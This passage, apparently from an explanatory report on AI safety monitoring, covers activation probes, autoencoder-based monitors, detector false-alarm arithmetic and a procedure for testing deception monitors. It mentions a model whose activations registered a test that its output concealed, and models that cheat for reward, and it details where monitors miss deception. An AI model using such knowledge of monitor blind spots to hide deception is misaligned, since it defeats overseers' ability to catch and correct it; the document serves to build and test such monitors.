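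A search through latents can also miss the concept that matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on artificial data, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are now an alternative to SAEs in this role. They use one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

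### What do laboratories use?

The monitoring systems that laboratories have described are generally cascades that start with activation probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five stages for the company's internal traffic: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and a human response. The probes check every token the model generates, according to the LessWrong post *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*.

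Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described similar cascades, which *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares. Anthropic's probes use all the model's layers and classify the user's request together with the response, while Google DeepMind's use one middle layer and classify only the request. Both cascades are meant to detect misuse by people, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, not models that deceive their users. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire describes probes that detect when a model cheats to get a high score, a problem closer to deception.

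Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of a model's mechanisms, built from interpretable components. Lindsey says the team now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some of Anthropic's monitors now rely on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

Laboratories use probes, but this is not evidence that the probes catch every kind of deception. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

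### The price of joining detectors

Separate detectors for each kind of deception look like a safe choice, but each one adds false alarms. If $n$ detectors each flag a share $\alpha$ of honest responses and their errors are independent, together they flag

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

Suppose a monitor flags a response when any of its 16 detectors fires, and each detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the detectors' errors are independent, the monitor's false-alarm rate is about 15%. Out of a million honest responses, it would send about 149,000 to the next stage, compared with 10,000 for a single detector. If the detectors all made the same errors, the monitor's rate would stay at 1%, so a developer has to measure the joint rate on real data.

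To hold the total at 1% with independent errors, each detector may flag only

$$1-0.99^{1/16} \approx 0.06\%$$

This lowers recall. Suppose a detector's scores on honest responses follow a normal distribution, and its scores on the kind of deception it targets have the same spread but a mean 3 standard deviations higher. At a false-alarm rate of 1% it catches 75% of that kind, and at 0.06% it catches 41%. A general probe that separated the same kind by only 2 standard deviations would catch 37% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so 16 special detectors would catch only slightly more. If the general probe did not separate that kind at all, it would catch 1%, and a special detector would be well worth adding.

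A developer should therefore start with one probe trained on all the labelled kinds, and add separate detectors only for the kinds it still misses. Suppose the general probe gets half of the 1% budget and two extra detectors get a quarter each. On the same assumptions, each extra detector catches about 58% of its kind. The general probe catches 66% of each kind it separates by 3 standard deviations, down from 75% when it had the whole budget.

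The same arithmetic applies to tokens. If a monitor checks 1,000 tokens per response and its errors on them are independent, keeping false alarms to 1% of responses requires a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.001% per token. Errors on neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, which would make the real limit less strict.

A newly discovered kind of deception may have only a few confirmed examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples. For their five best probes, using all the available negative examples instead of a balanced set raised recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by an average of 9 percentage points for spam emails and 3 points for dishonest answers. But when they tested the spam probes on text messages, recall fell by 3 points. Doubling the positive examples with ones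 written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but using model-written examples to multiply the set by 10 or 20 made the probes worse.

Using more computation for each check can also improve a probe. Tillman and Mossing (2025) describe prompted probing in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. This method adds a description of the monitoring task to the model's input before applying the probe to its activations. For a broad category, the description could include the category's definition.

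### A test procedure

A test for a broad monitor could go as follows:

1. Define the category and list its known kinds. Label every test response yes or no for each kind, and include honest responses that resemble deception, such as an open refusal to reveal a password.
2. Set the threshold on honest responses only, for the whole monitor at once. With a false-alarm rate of 0.06% for one detector, it takes about 16,000 honest responses to see ten false alarms, so a small set cannot fix such a threshold.
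3. Measure recall for each kind at that threshold, and report the lowest figure along with the average.
4. Withhold one kind at a time from training and measure recall on it. If the monitor uses latents, choose them without the withheld kind too.
5. Collect deceptive responses that fit none of the listed kinds and measure recall on them separately. Because this is a residual class, compare its results only between tests that use the same list.
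6. Repeat the test on new kinds of data, such as other languages, computer code and long agent tasks, and whenever the model or the SAE changes.

The third step needs more examples than developers might expect. If a monitor catches all 20 examples of one kind, its true recall on that kind could be as low as 86% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). The limit rises to 95% with 60 examples and no misses, and to 99% with 300 examples and no misses.

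The fourth step gives the best available estimate of how the monitor would do on a kind that nobody has thought of. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the kinds on a list tend to resemble each other. A probe trained on counterfeits might catch forgeries only because the two are similar, so it is better to withhold related kinds together. The harmless examples should also differ between training and testing, as they did in the Google DeepMind test. Otherwise, the test cannot show whether the monitor raises false alarms on unfamiliar honest text.

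The fifth step requires finding deception that the monitor did not flag, and random checks are a slow way to find it. Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a million responses, and 100 of those flags are correct. Reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen responses from the other 990,000 and find no deception. At 95% confidence, up to about 0.1% of the unflagged responses, or 990, could still be deceptive. The monitor's recall could therefore be anywhere from about 9% to 100%.

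Reviewers can find more misses by reading responses that scored just below the threshold, or that a different type of monitor flagged. OpenAI lists recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the monitor) among its tests. None of these methods gives an unbiased estimate of recall, because the cases are not a random sample of all deception. But developers can label each confirmed miss and, if it belongs to no listed kind of deception, add a new kind to test.
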